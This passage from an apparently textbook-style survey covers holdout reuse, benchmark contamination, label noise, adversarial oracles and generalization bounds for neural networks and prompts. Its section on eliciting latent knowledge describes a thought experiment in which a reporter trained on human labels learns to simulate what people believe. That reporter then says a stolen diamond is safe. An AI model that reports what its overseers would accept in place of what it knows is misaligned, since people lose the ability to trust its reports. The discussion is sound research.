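For the margin of 2.3 points to hold, she must also choose all 1,000 classifiers before she tests any of them. People usually test one classifier, look at the result and then decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that the later classifiers then depend on the held-out set, so it no longer gives a fair test of them.

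Using held-out scores to build a classifier can make its held-out error much lower than its true error. Suppose the expert's labels are coin tosses, so every classifier has a true error of 50%. The collector records 40 features, which gives practically every specimen its own description, and holds out 1,000 mushrooms. She tests 1,000 random rules on them, reverses each rule that scores below 50%, and combines them all in a majority vote. Each rule is now slightly better than chance on the held-out mushrooms, and these advantages add up, so the vote gets about 79% of them right. On new mushrooms it is still right half the time. For 1,001 classifiers chosen in advance, the union bound would have put the largest gap between held-out and true error at about 7 points, but here the gap is 29 points.

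Dwork and colleagues proposed two ways to make a held-out set reusable. In the first, *Thresholdout*, the collector never sees the held-out mushrooms. A program compares each classifier's accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the held-out set. If the two are close, the program only confirms that they are. If they aren't, it returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added. No single held-out mushroom has much effect on the answers, so she can't fit her next classifier to individual mushrooms. The number of classifiers she can safely check grows exponentially with the number n of held-out examples, as long as the number of checks that reveal overfitting grows no faster than n².

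The second method uses a counting argument, like the one for short rules. If the collector has learned only the answers to k yes/no questions from the held-out set, the next classifier she tests is one of at most 2ᵏ possibilities. With 10,000 held-out examples, the margin for that classifier is 3 points after 20 answers and 19 points after 1,000. But if she only asks whether each classifier passes some check, and stops after the fifth failure, far fewer sequences of answers are possible, and the margin after 1,000 questions is only about 4 points.

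Even with these methods, a held-out set can't be reused indefinitely. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can use n held-out examples to accurately answer more than about n² questions from an adversary who knows the distribution and chooses each question based on earlier answers.

Held-out examples can also affect training before anyone runs a test. If two mushrooms come from one clump and only one is held out, that one isn't a fresh specimen, because the other is in the training set. Choosing which features to record by looking at all the data before splitting it causes a similar problem. Such *leakage* is common. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites work by Kapoor and Narayanan, who in 2023 found it in hundreds of machine-learning papers from many fields.

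### Rebuilding two well-known test sets

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years improving image classifiers on the same two public test sets, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories. Many had tuned their classifiers directly on the test images, so there was good reason to suspect that the published accuracies were too high. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by making new test sets for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

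The researchers copied the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the collection that had supplied the old ones, and two of them took the role of the original labellers. For ImageNet, they took photographs from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and showed each to at least ten online workers, who selected the ones that matched a given category. The share of workers who select a photograph is its *selection frequency*. The researchers picked 10,000 photographs with roughly the same spread of selection frequencies as the original test set.

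Every classifier was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance could explain only a point or two of the drop.

On CIFAR-10, the newest classifiers lost the least accuracy. The best one fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method from before modern neural networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. If reuse of the old test set were to blame, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, because they had come out of the most rounds of tuning. Each additional point on the old test set went with about 1.7 points on the new one (1.1 for ImageNet), and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse was an unlikely cause, though they couldn't rule out a loss that was the same for every classifier. Reuse may have been harmless because the classifiers people tried were fairly similar, so there were few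 really different candidates.

They suspected instead that the new images were slightly harder. They made another correctly labeled ImageNet test set from the photographs that workers selected most often, and average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set. It had been 12 points lower on the matched set, whose labels were also correct.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a reason why the matched photographs were harder. With only about ten workers per photograph, a selection frequency is a rough estimate. Most of the Flickr candidates were poor examples of their category, so a high score was often due to chance. The same score was more likely to be accurate for a photograph from the original test set. When 40 new workers looked at each photograph, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old set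 and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for this, they could attribute all but 3.6 points (± 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop to the difference in selection frequency.

So years of reuse seem to have inflated the measured accuracy on these two test sets by a few points at most, and the classifiers' rankings held. This is reassuring about tuning on a test set, but it is little evidence about the effect of training on one.

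### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn from so much text that published test questions are hard to keep out of it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four publicly available base models, which are language models that have not been fine-tuned. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, let it keep writing after its answer, and searched the output for other questions from the same test. They counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and its reference answer, neither of which was in the input.

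Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one HumanEval problem, it even reproduced a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K. When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

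That fall exaggerates how much the model gained. Its GSM8K score dropped from 91.21% to 17.21%, but 80.1% of the problems were automatically counted as wrong because the model had recited them. These figures imply that it solved about 92% of the problems it recited and about 86% of the rest. On HumanEval it solved every problem, including the few it didn't recite. Even the 86% may not reflect how well it handles unfamiliar problems, because a model may have trained on a problem without reciting it. Measuring that ability requires writing new problems.

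An easier substitute is to alter existing problems. The same researchers repeated a comparison on 89 programming tasks, before and after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder, as with the new ImageNet photographs. Difficulty can't explain another result, though. One task asked for a harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale and gave no vocal ranges, but when the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden test checked.

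### An oracle that makes random mistakes

Even an unused held-out set gets its labels from the oracle, which can be wrong. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies the case where the oracle mislabels each example independently with some probability η below one half.

A classifier with true error p can disagree with such a label in two ways. It can be wrong when the label is right, which has probability p(1 − η), or right when the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − p)η. These add up to η + p(1 − 2η). If the expert mislabels 20% of mushrooms, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the labels and a rule with a true error of 5% disagrees with 23%. The noise shrinks the gap between them from 5 points to 3, but the perfect rule still disagrees with fewer labels. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will therefore find a good one if it has enough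 examples. Blum (2022) points out in *Learning from noisy data, intro to SQ model* that the learner's rule is then closer to f than the labels it learned from.

Wrong labels increase the number of examples needed because they multiply the gap by 1 − 2η. The number needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so it rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2η)². This factor is 2.8 when 20% of labels are wrong, 25 at 40%, and 100 at 45%. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* shows that no learner can do much better in general.

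Random mistakes are still cheaper than the agnostic setting. *Noise in Classification* (2020) explains that the number of examples then grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². To see why, compare the correct conjunction with one whose true error is 5%. They differ on 5% of mushrooms, and only those mushrooms affect which of the two has fewer disagreements. The bad rule can draw level only if at least half of the labels on those mushrooms are wrong. Bounding that probability and applying the union bound gives

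m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))).

With perfect labels, this is the earlier formula, which gave 312 examples for the conjunctions. It gives 1,560 when 20% of the labels are wrong, 15,434 when 40% are wrong, and about 62,000 when 45% are wrong.

The fast method for finding a conjunction has to change, because a single wrong label could make it delete a correct requirement. Blum describes a remedy for "or" rules that also works for conjunctions. Suppose f requires a foul smell. Then mushrooms without a foul smell are never poisonous, and the expert calls them poisonous only by mistake, in a share η of cases. If f doesn't require a foul smell and some mushrooms without one are poisonous, the expert calls a larger share of them poisonous. The learner estimates this share for every possible requirement and keeps those for which it is close to η.

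On a held-out set, the collector can calculate the true error as (measured error − η)/(1 − 2η). If she measures 23% and η is 20%, the true error is 5%. But she must know η precisely, because the same measurement would mean a true error of 7.8% if η were 18% and 1.8% if it were 22%. Angluin and Laird showed how to estimate η from the examples themselves, assuming the class contains f.

### An oracle that tries to mislead

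Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* considers a hostile oracle instead of a careless one. With probability η, an adversary can replace an example with any mushroom and any label. If η is at least ε/(1 + ε), no learner can guarantee a true error below ε, however many examples it has. To guarantee an error below 5%, for example, η must be below about 4.8%.

A simplified version of their proof shows why. Suppose 5% of mushrooms have green spores, and two rules disagree only about these. The adversary controls one example in 21 and always supplies a green-spored mushroom with the wrong label. Honest green-spored mushrooms are 5% of the other 20, which is also one in 21. Half of the green-spored mushrooms in the sample are therefore labelled poisonous and half edible, whichever rule is true. The learner gets the same data in both cases, so whichever label it chooses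 for green-spored mushrooms is wrong in one of them. It could instead toss a coin for each green-spored mushroom, which would halve its average error. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* proves that classifiers that randomize in this way can withstand a higher rate of tampering, up to 2ε/(1 + 2ε).

This attack requires the adversary to choose the mushroom as well as the label. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) shows that an adversary who can only falsify the labels of a random share η of the examples is no harder to deal with than an expert who makes random mistakes. The adversary can't concentrate the false labels on mushrooms with green spores, so correct labels still outnumber false ones for every kind of mushroom.

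### Mistakes with a pattern

An honest expert who always confuses two species can concentrate mistakes in the same way. If the expert calls every green-spored mushroom edible, so does f, and the learner learns this mistake just as it would learn a correct label. If the same expert labels the held-out set, the measured error there can be zero.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated how often labels are wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used trained classifiers to flag examples whose labels looked doubtful, then had five online workers judge each one (or each of a sample, for the two largest sets). An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with its label. On average, about half of the flagged examples were errors by this test. The estimated error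 rates averaged 3.3% across the ten sets, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. ImageNet's rate was 5.83%.

These estimates are low because the workers saw only flagged examples. Experts who reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet photographs found a problem with 16% of the labels, which suggests a total nearer 20%. In more than half of these cases, however, the given label fit the photograph and so did another. The experts found that the given label was wrong and the other label offered was right for only 3.2% of the 1,000 photographs.

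If 3% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 97%. A classifier that scores 99% must reproduce at least two thirds of the mistakes. This is possible because most of the errors follow patterns that a classifier can learn from similar errors in the training set. Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 classifiers on only the ImageNet photographs for which workers checking the labels had agreed on a different one. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first.

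Some of that reversal is unavoidable, since a classifier that matches the wrong label on a photograph can't also match the right one. The corrected labels may also favour ResNets such as ResNet-18, because a ResNet-50, a larger network of the same design, flagged the photographs and supplied the alternative label that the workers saw. But the large networks did repeat the wrong labels more often, on photographs they hadn't trained on. The corrections hardly affected the rankings over the whole test set. The researchers estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of these mislabelled photographs rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

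### Labels that record something else

Careful labelling doesn't help if the labels record the wrong quantity, such as healthcare costs instead of healthcare needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of this substitution in a widely used commercial program that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care.

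The program gave each patient a risk score based on predicted costs. Obermeyer said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost figures efficiently summarize a person's needs, are available in many data sets and need no cleaning. Patients at or above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for extra help. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, Black patients at that threshold had on average 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

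A held-out set labelled with costs would not have shown this, because the program could predict costs well and still rank patients wrongly by need. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness, which the program was not predicting. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted health. Chicago Booth reports that this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

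### A model that predicts the labeller

The researchers could check the cost labels because the patients' records contained other evidence of illness. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, is about cases where the labelers can't tell what is true, although the model may contain the information.

Their example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's equipment and predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the plans by the predicted video. Some plans would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look fine. The system has to take the tampering into account to predict that video correctly, so its internal calculations should contain information about it. The designers therefore train an additional component, the *reporter*,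 to use those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training labels, but only for plans simple enough that they are sure of the answer.

Two different reporters have zero training error on these labels. A *direct translator* converts the system's information about the diamond into an answer. A *human simulator* calculates what a person would answer after seeing the video. The two agree on every training example because the people are right about all of them. Once a plan is complicated enough to fool the people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

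A held-out set labelled by the same people can't show which of the two reporters is right. Both answer correctly on cases the labellers can judge, but when a case fools the labellers, its label is wrong and the direct translator's correct answer counts as a mistake. If tampering fools the labellers in 1% of the training examples, the direct translator has a training error of 1% and the human simulator has none, so a learner that minimises training error will choose the simulator. Random slips by the labellers wouldn't favour either reporter, because neither can predict them.

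This is a thought experiment, and Christiano and colleagues don't claim to know which reporter training would produce. They find it plausible that training would lead to the direct translator, since the system already has the information and the reporter only has to put it into human terms. They also assume for simplicity that the system and the people both reason with tidy networks of probabilities. They expect the messiness of real systems to make an honest reporter harder to train, if anything.

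When two reporters have the same training error, only the learner's inductive bias can determine which one it learns. A preference for simple reporters may not help, because imitating a person's reasoning could be simpler than translating the system's information. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the system's internal state. The human simulator's answers depend only on the plan and the video, so it should earn less of this reward. But a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video, and then answer as if it were true. Its answers would vary with the internal state without being any more accurate.

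The designers could tell the two reporters apart with even a few cases where the video fools people and someone has opened the vault to test the diamond.

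## Obtaining error guarantees for neural networks

A neural network computes its answer through layers of simple arithmetic, controlled by adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training usually starts from random weights and proceeds by *stochastic gradient descent*, in which a program takes a few examples at a time and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error on them. We can measure the finished network's error on a held-out set, but guaranteeing a low error from the training examples alone is harder. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that a network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of weights, so the usual bounds are vacuous unless there are at least as many examples as weights. Many image classifiers, however, have 30 or more weights per training example.

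### The same network on real and random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that better constants would not solve the problem. They trained standard networks on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with labels drawn at random from the ten classes. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy both times. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, no better than guessing, after training on the random ones.

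The researchers used the same training settings for the random labels, and training took at most a few times longer. Networks could also fit the labels when random noise replaced the photographs. On ImageNet, with more than a million photographs and random labels from 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy.

*Regularisation* means discouraging a network from fitting its examples too closely, for example by penalising large weights. It helps, but it can't fully explain the success of large networks, which many people had credited to it. Without any regularisation, Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet it fell further, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but this was still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. With two kinds of regularisation switched on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels.

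Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different inputs with d features. For 100 different mushroom descriptions with ten features, that is 210 weights. Ten weights combine the ten answers into one number, for instance by reading them as binary digits, so that each description gets a different number. We then sort the mushrooms by number and place a threshold just below each number. Each of the 100 units in the first layer outputs how far a mushroom's number exceeds one threshold, or zero if it doesn't. The lowest number exceeds only one threshold, so we can set that unit's output weight to give the mushroom the right label. The next number exceeds two thresholds, and the second output weight can correct whatever the first one gives that mushroom. Continuing this way fits all 100 labels.

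The random-label experiment rules out guarantees based only on the functions the network can compute, the number of examples and the training error. These were the same in both CIFAR-10 runs, so any bound that depends only on them has the same value for both. When labels are drawn at random from ten classes, every classifier has a true error of 90%, so a valid bound must be at least 90%. The bound must then also be at least 90% for the network trained on the true labels, which misclassified only 14% of the test photographs.

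### Counting only the classifiers that training returns

A bound can leave out the functions that training never returns on real data. For example, gradient descent may return networks whose weights are small or close to their starting values. Many later bounds therefore use the sizes of the weights, or how far they moved during training, instead of the number of weights, which older bounds used.

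Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds can get worse as the training set grows. They trained a five-layer network on different numbers of handwritten digits from MNIST. At the rates they measured, ten times as many examples would cut the test error by nearly two thirds but make the bounds almost five times as large. The weights move further when there are more examples to fit, and this outweighs the benefit of the larger sample. (The bounds behaved better when each training step used a larger batch of examples.)

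They also proved that in some cases uniform convergence fails whichever smaller class is chosen. In their simplest example, each input has a few useful features and very many that are pure noise. To get the classifier's weights, the learner adds up all the training inputs labelled +1 and subtracts all those labelled −1. The classifier multiplies each feature of an input by its weight, adds the results to get a score, and predicts +1 if the score is positive.

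For an input labeled +1, the useful features contribute 4 to the score. If the input is new, its noise is unrelated to the noise in the weights and contributes very little, so the classifier is almost always right. If the input was in the training sample, its own noise is part of the weights and adds about 32, for a score of about 36. If we then reverse the sign of every noise feature in the training sample, the score drops to about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier misclassifies every example in the reversed sample.

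The noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample was as likely to be drawn as the original. Uniform convergence requires that, on nearly every sample, every classifier in the class has a training error close to its true error. Here a classifier with a true error near zero has an error of 100% on an ordinary sample, so no uniform convergence bound can be much below 100%. We may exclude a share δ of the samples, but we must exclude the same samples for all classifiers, and nearly every classifier has its own bad sample. The bound stays near 100% even if the class contains only classifiers with a low true error that the learner returns.

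Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network trained in the ordinary way to tell apart points on two spheres, with radii 1 and 1.1. They moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network got all of these points wrong, though its error on fresh points was low.

The proof covers bounds that limit the gap between training error and true error in both directions. It doesn't cover networks trained with explicit regularisation. Nagarajan and Kolter show that standard PAC-Bayes bounds, described below, have the same problem in their examples. A narrower form of uniform convergence, which considers only rules that fit the sample exactly, can still succeed. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) uses it to give useful guarantees for some problems of predicting numbers. The reversed sample doesn't rule out these guarantees, because the classifier doesn't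 fit it.

### Error that rises and then falls again

Textbooks often say that error on new inputs first falls as a class grows, because the class contains better rules, and then rises, because the learner starts to fit accidents of the sample. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues found that the error can fall again if the class keeps growing. They called this *double descent*.

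In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers on 10,000 MNIST digits using different numbers of randomly generated features. As the number of features increased, the test error fell, rose to a peak at 10,000 features, and then fell below its earlier minimum. At the peak, the classifiers had just enough features to fit every training example, and they did no better than guessing on the test set.

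With just enough features to fit the sample, only one setting of the weights works, and those weights may be extreme. With more features, many settings fit, and the learner can choose the one with the smallest weights, which tends to give a smoother function. When Belkin and colleagues fitted curves to ten points, their measure of weight size was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000.

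We can calculate the effect exactly for *linear regression*, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. Suppose there are 100 examples, the features are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, and the learner picks the smallest of the weights that fit the examples best. The table shows how much noise in the training labels adds to the expected squared error on new inputs, as a multiple of the noise's variance.

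| Features | 50 | 90 | 98 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error added by noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

For p features, this is p/(99 − p) up to 98 features and 100/(p − 101) from 102 features. The figure is low at 1,000 features, but the predictions are still poor, because the smallest weights that fit 100 examples capture only a tenth of a pattern spread over 1,000 such features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that a larger model isn't always better, because the curve also depends on the noise, the features and the training method.

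The evidence for neural networks is less clear. Belkin and colleagues also reported double descent in a two-layer network on MNIST, but *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) found that the second fall in error began exactly where they had changed how they chose the starting weights, so it may have been an artefact. Double descent still appeared on CIFAR when the starting weights were chosen the same way throughout. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because measures such as stopping training early remove the peak. The risky choice is a network only just large enough to fit noisy labels.

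### When fitting the noise does little harm

If some labels are wrong, a network with zero training error has learned the wrong labels too. Sometimes this hardly affects its answers on new inputs, which is called *benign overfitting*. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when this happens for linear models that use the smallest weights that fit the examples exactly.

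The classifier has to fit the noise using combinations of features that vary little between inputs and so have little effect on predictions. These weak combinations must far outnumber the examples. Each wrong label then changes a huge number of weights slightly, and a new input is unlikely to align with those changes. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, the noise features also let the classifier fit its sample without affecting most new inputs.

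Suppose there are n examples, k important combinations and M equally weak ones. If the weak combinations have a small enough total variance, the noise adds k/n + n/M times its own variance to the squared error, up to a constant. With 10,000 examples, 100 important combinations and a million weak ones, this factor is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With only 10,000 weak combinations, the second term alone is 1, so the noise adds an error comparable to its own variance.

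These conditions are demanding, and *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that results for bell-curve data may not carry over to other data if the learner measures the size of the weights differently. Many methods that fit noisy labels perfectly have a *tempered* error, which is higher than the Bayes error but limited. The nearest-neighbour rule is the classic example. Suppose the expert mislabels 20% of mushrooms at random and the sample is so large that every new mushroom has a near-identical neighbour. The rule copies the neighbour's label, which differs from the expert's label for the new mushroom when exactly one of the two is wrong. This happens 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, while the best possible classifier disagrees with the expert 20% of the time. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) cites the general upper limit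 of twice the Bayes error.

Overfitting can also be *catastrophic*, meaning that fitting the noise ruins the predictions. According to *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), a classifier that fits every label stores the same amount of noise in all three cases. For 100 mushrooms with a 20% chance of a wrong label, that is about 72 bits. The cases differ in how much the stored noise affects the answers on new inputs, which can't be determined from the perfect fit.

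Overfitting in ordinary networks seems to be closer to tempered than to benign. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, the networks always fitted the training labels perfectly, and the test error rose steadily towards 90%. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) cites a proof that, for a simple task with some flipped labels, two-layer networks overfit benignly when the number of features is at least about n² log n. For 50,000 examples, that is on the order of 27 billion features, whereas a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072. With a single feature, the overfitting was only tempered.

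### A bound that depends on the length of the description

The random-label experiment rules out bounds that treat every function in the class alike, but a bound can also depend on which function the learner returns. The simplest such bound uses the number of bits needed to describe that function.

Before seeing any data, the collector gives every possible classifier a binary code word, chosen so that no code word is the beginning of another. Under this condition, adding up 2⁻ᵏ for every classifier, where k is the length of its code word in bits, gives at most 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error of a single fixed classifier exceeds its training error on n independent examples by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2nε²). In the earlier union bound, every hypothesis got an equal share of the total risk δ. This time, a classifier with a k-bit code word gets a share of δ × 2⁻ᵏ.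 Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to this share and solving for ε gives the largest gap we need to allow. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The class can be infinite, as long as every classifier in it has a code word. The table shows the gap for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Length of description | Largest gap, in percentage points |
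|---|---|
| 32 million bits | 1,489 |
| 166,000 bits | 107 |
| 10,000 bits | 26 |
| 1,000 bits | 8 |
| 356 bits | 5 |

A network with a million weights takes 32 million bits to describe at the usual 32 bits per weight, so its bound is vacuous. The bound on the gap falls below 100 percentage points only if the whole description fits into about 18 kilobytes.

The row for 166,000 bits shows how this bound separates real labels from random ones. Listing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about that many bits. A classifier that fits them all almost certainly needs a description about that long, like the lookup table for coin tosses, so its bound is vacuous, as it should be. A network that fits real labels may have a much shorter description, but we have to find that description to get a better bound.

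### Prior, posterior and divergence

The bound gets looser with every bit used to specify the weights, even though many of those bits may not matter. If a weight can vary between 0.3 and 0.5 without affecting the network's answers, specifying it to eight decimal places is unnecessary. *PAC-Bayes* bounds avoid requiring this precision by giving a guarantee for a distribution of classifiers.

The *prior* P is a distribution over classifiers that the collector chooses before seeing the data. The *posterior* Q is a distribution that she may choose afterwards, usually one concentrated on classifiers that fit well. (Neither has to express anybody's beliefs.) The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. It is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over classifiers h drawn from Q. In the version that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use, with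 probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

If Q puts all its weight on one classifier with a k-bit code word and a prior probability of 2⁻ᵏ, the divergence is k ln 2, and we get almost the same bound as before. Spreading Q over several classifiers reduces the divergence. Suppose the collector's prior gives the 59,049 conjunctions of mushroom features equal probability. If she settles on one conjunction, the divergence is ln 59,049, or about 11. If 100 conjunctions do about equally well and she draws one of them at random for each new mushroom, the divergence is ln 590, or about 6.4. With 1,000 mushrooms and δ = 0.05, the gap shrinks from 9.5 to 8.2 points.

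For a neural network, the posterior is typically a normal distribution around each trained weight, which is wide if the weight's exact value matters little. The guarantee then applies to a *stochastic* network, which draws new weights from these distributions for each input, not to the network with the original trained weights.

### The first guarantees below 100%

Dziugaite and Roy chose the posterior by minimising the PAC-Bayes bound, and obtained the first non-vacuous numerical bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. Their stochastic networks had millions of weights, at least ten times the number of training examples.

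Lotfi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, later obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models by making the model's description very short. They kept the random starting weights fixed, which add nothing to the description because anyone can regenerate them, and allowed training to change the model only in a restricted way. *LoRA*, a common method of this kind, adds the product of two narrow matrices to each large table of weights. Lotfi and colleagues generated those matrices from a much shorter list of trained numbers, so only the list had to be described. The bounds covered both the model's error in predicting the next piece of text and its log loss, the number of bits it needs to encode the text, whereas LoRA alone gave a vacuous bound on the prediction error.

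In these bounds, n is the number of documents, because words in the same document aren't independent. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) instead sets n to the much larger number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

Such guarantees apply to compressed models, which usually perform worse than the ones people want to use. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, setting the weights on all the noise features to zero gives a simple classifier with a good bound, but no two-sided uniform convergence bound can extend that guarantee to the original classifier.

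### Certifying a network through a simpler one

Bazinet and colleagues get around this by comparing the two classifiers directly. They call the network they want to certify the *target*, and train a simpler *surrogate* with a good bound of its own. The target can be wrong about an input only if the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree. The target's true error is therefore at most the surrogate's true error plus the probability that they disagree. That probability can be estimated on fresh unlabelled inputs, and the target can be trained in any way.

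The targets were a network for MNIST digits and a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10. These are the bounds on their true error, with 99% confidence for the method:

| Source of the guarantee | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Surrogate with a short description | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Surrogate determined by a few training examples (sample compression) | 3.90% | 57.13% |
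| Stochastic surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| No surrogate, bound based on the size of the target's weights | about 3 × 10⁸% | about 4 × 10²¹% |
| Measured test error of the target | 0.50% | 5.84% |

These bounds are much tighter than the weight-based ones, but the best of them rely on held-back labels. The surrogate in the top row gets its guarantee from an ordinary test on examples it wasn't trained on. For the short-description surrogate on CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a network on half of the training data and then described only the later changes to it, which took about 30 bytes. These changes barely improved the network, if at all, so the surrogate's bound of 20.15% comes mainly from testing the network on the other half. Disagreement with the target adds the remaining 15 points.

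A collector who has labelled test images can get a much tighter limit by testing the target itself. An error of 5.84% on 10,000 images gives an upper limit of about 6.4% with 99% confidence. The surrogate method is more useful when fresh inputs are plentiful but fresh labels aren't. It can also bound the difference between two large networks when neither has a useful bound of its own. Bazinet and colleagues compressed two language models to 4 bits per weight and showed that, in the best case for each, the error rose by at most about 2 points.

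They also certified DistilBERT and GPT-2 as classifiers of positive and negative product reviews. Here they bounded the Huber loss, a measure of error that was always below 0.18 in this setup. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and an informative bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010, but its bound of 0.152 was not far below the maximum.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, bound the log loss of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B using the number of distinct internal features active across a data set. The bound becomes non-vacuous with about 50,000 evaluation samples. They acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the finished model's loss would give a tighter bound, but value theirs because it may help explain why the model works.

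### Guarantees for prompts

People often adapt a language model to a task by changing only the *prompt*, the text that tells it what to do. The weights stay the same, so the hypothesis class is the set of possible prompts, and a short prompt is a hypothesis with a short description.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tested this by prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify online comments as hate speech or not. Their prior was the probability that a language model would write a given prompt after reading a sentence about the task, so natural prompts had short descriptions. "Is this hate speech?" had a probability of about 1 in 37 million, equivalent to a 25-bit description. With this prompt, Gemini misclassified 13.1% of the training comments and 11.2% of the test comments, and the bound on its true error was 46.8%, with 90% confidence. That bound is only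 slightly below the 50% error expected from random guessing, but the search had used at most 160 labelled comments per prompt.

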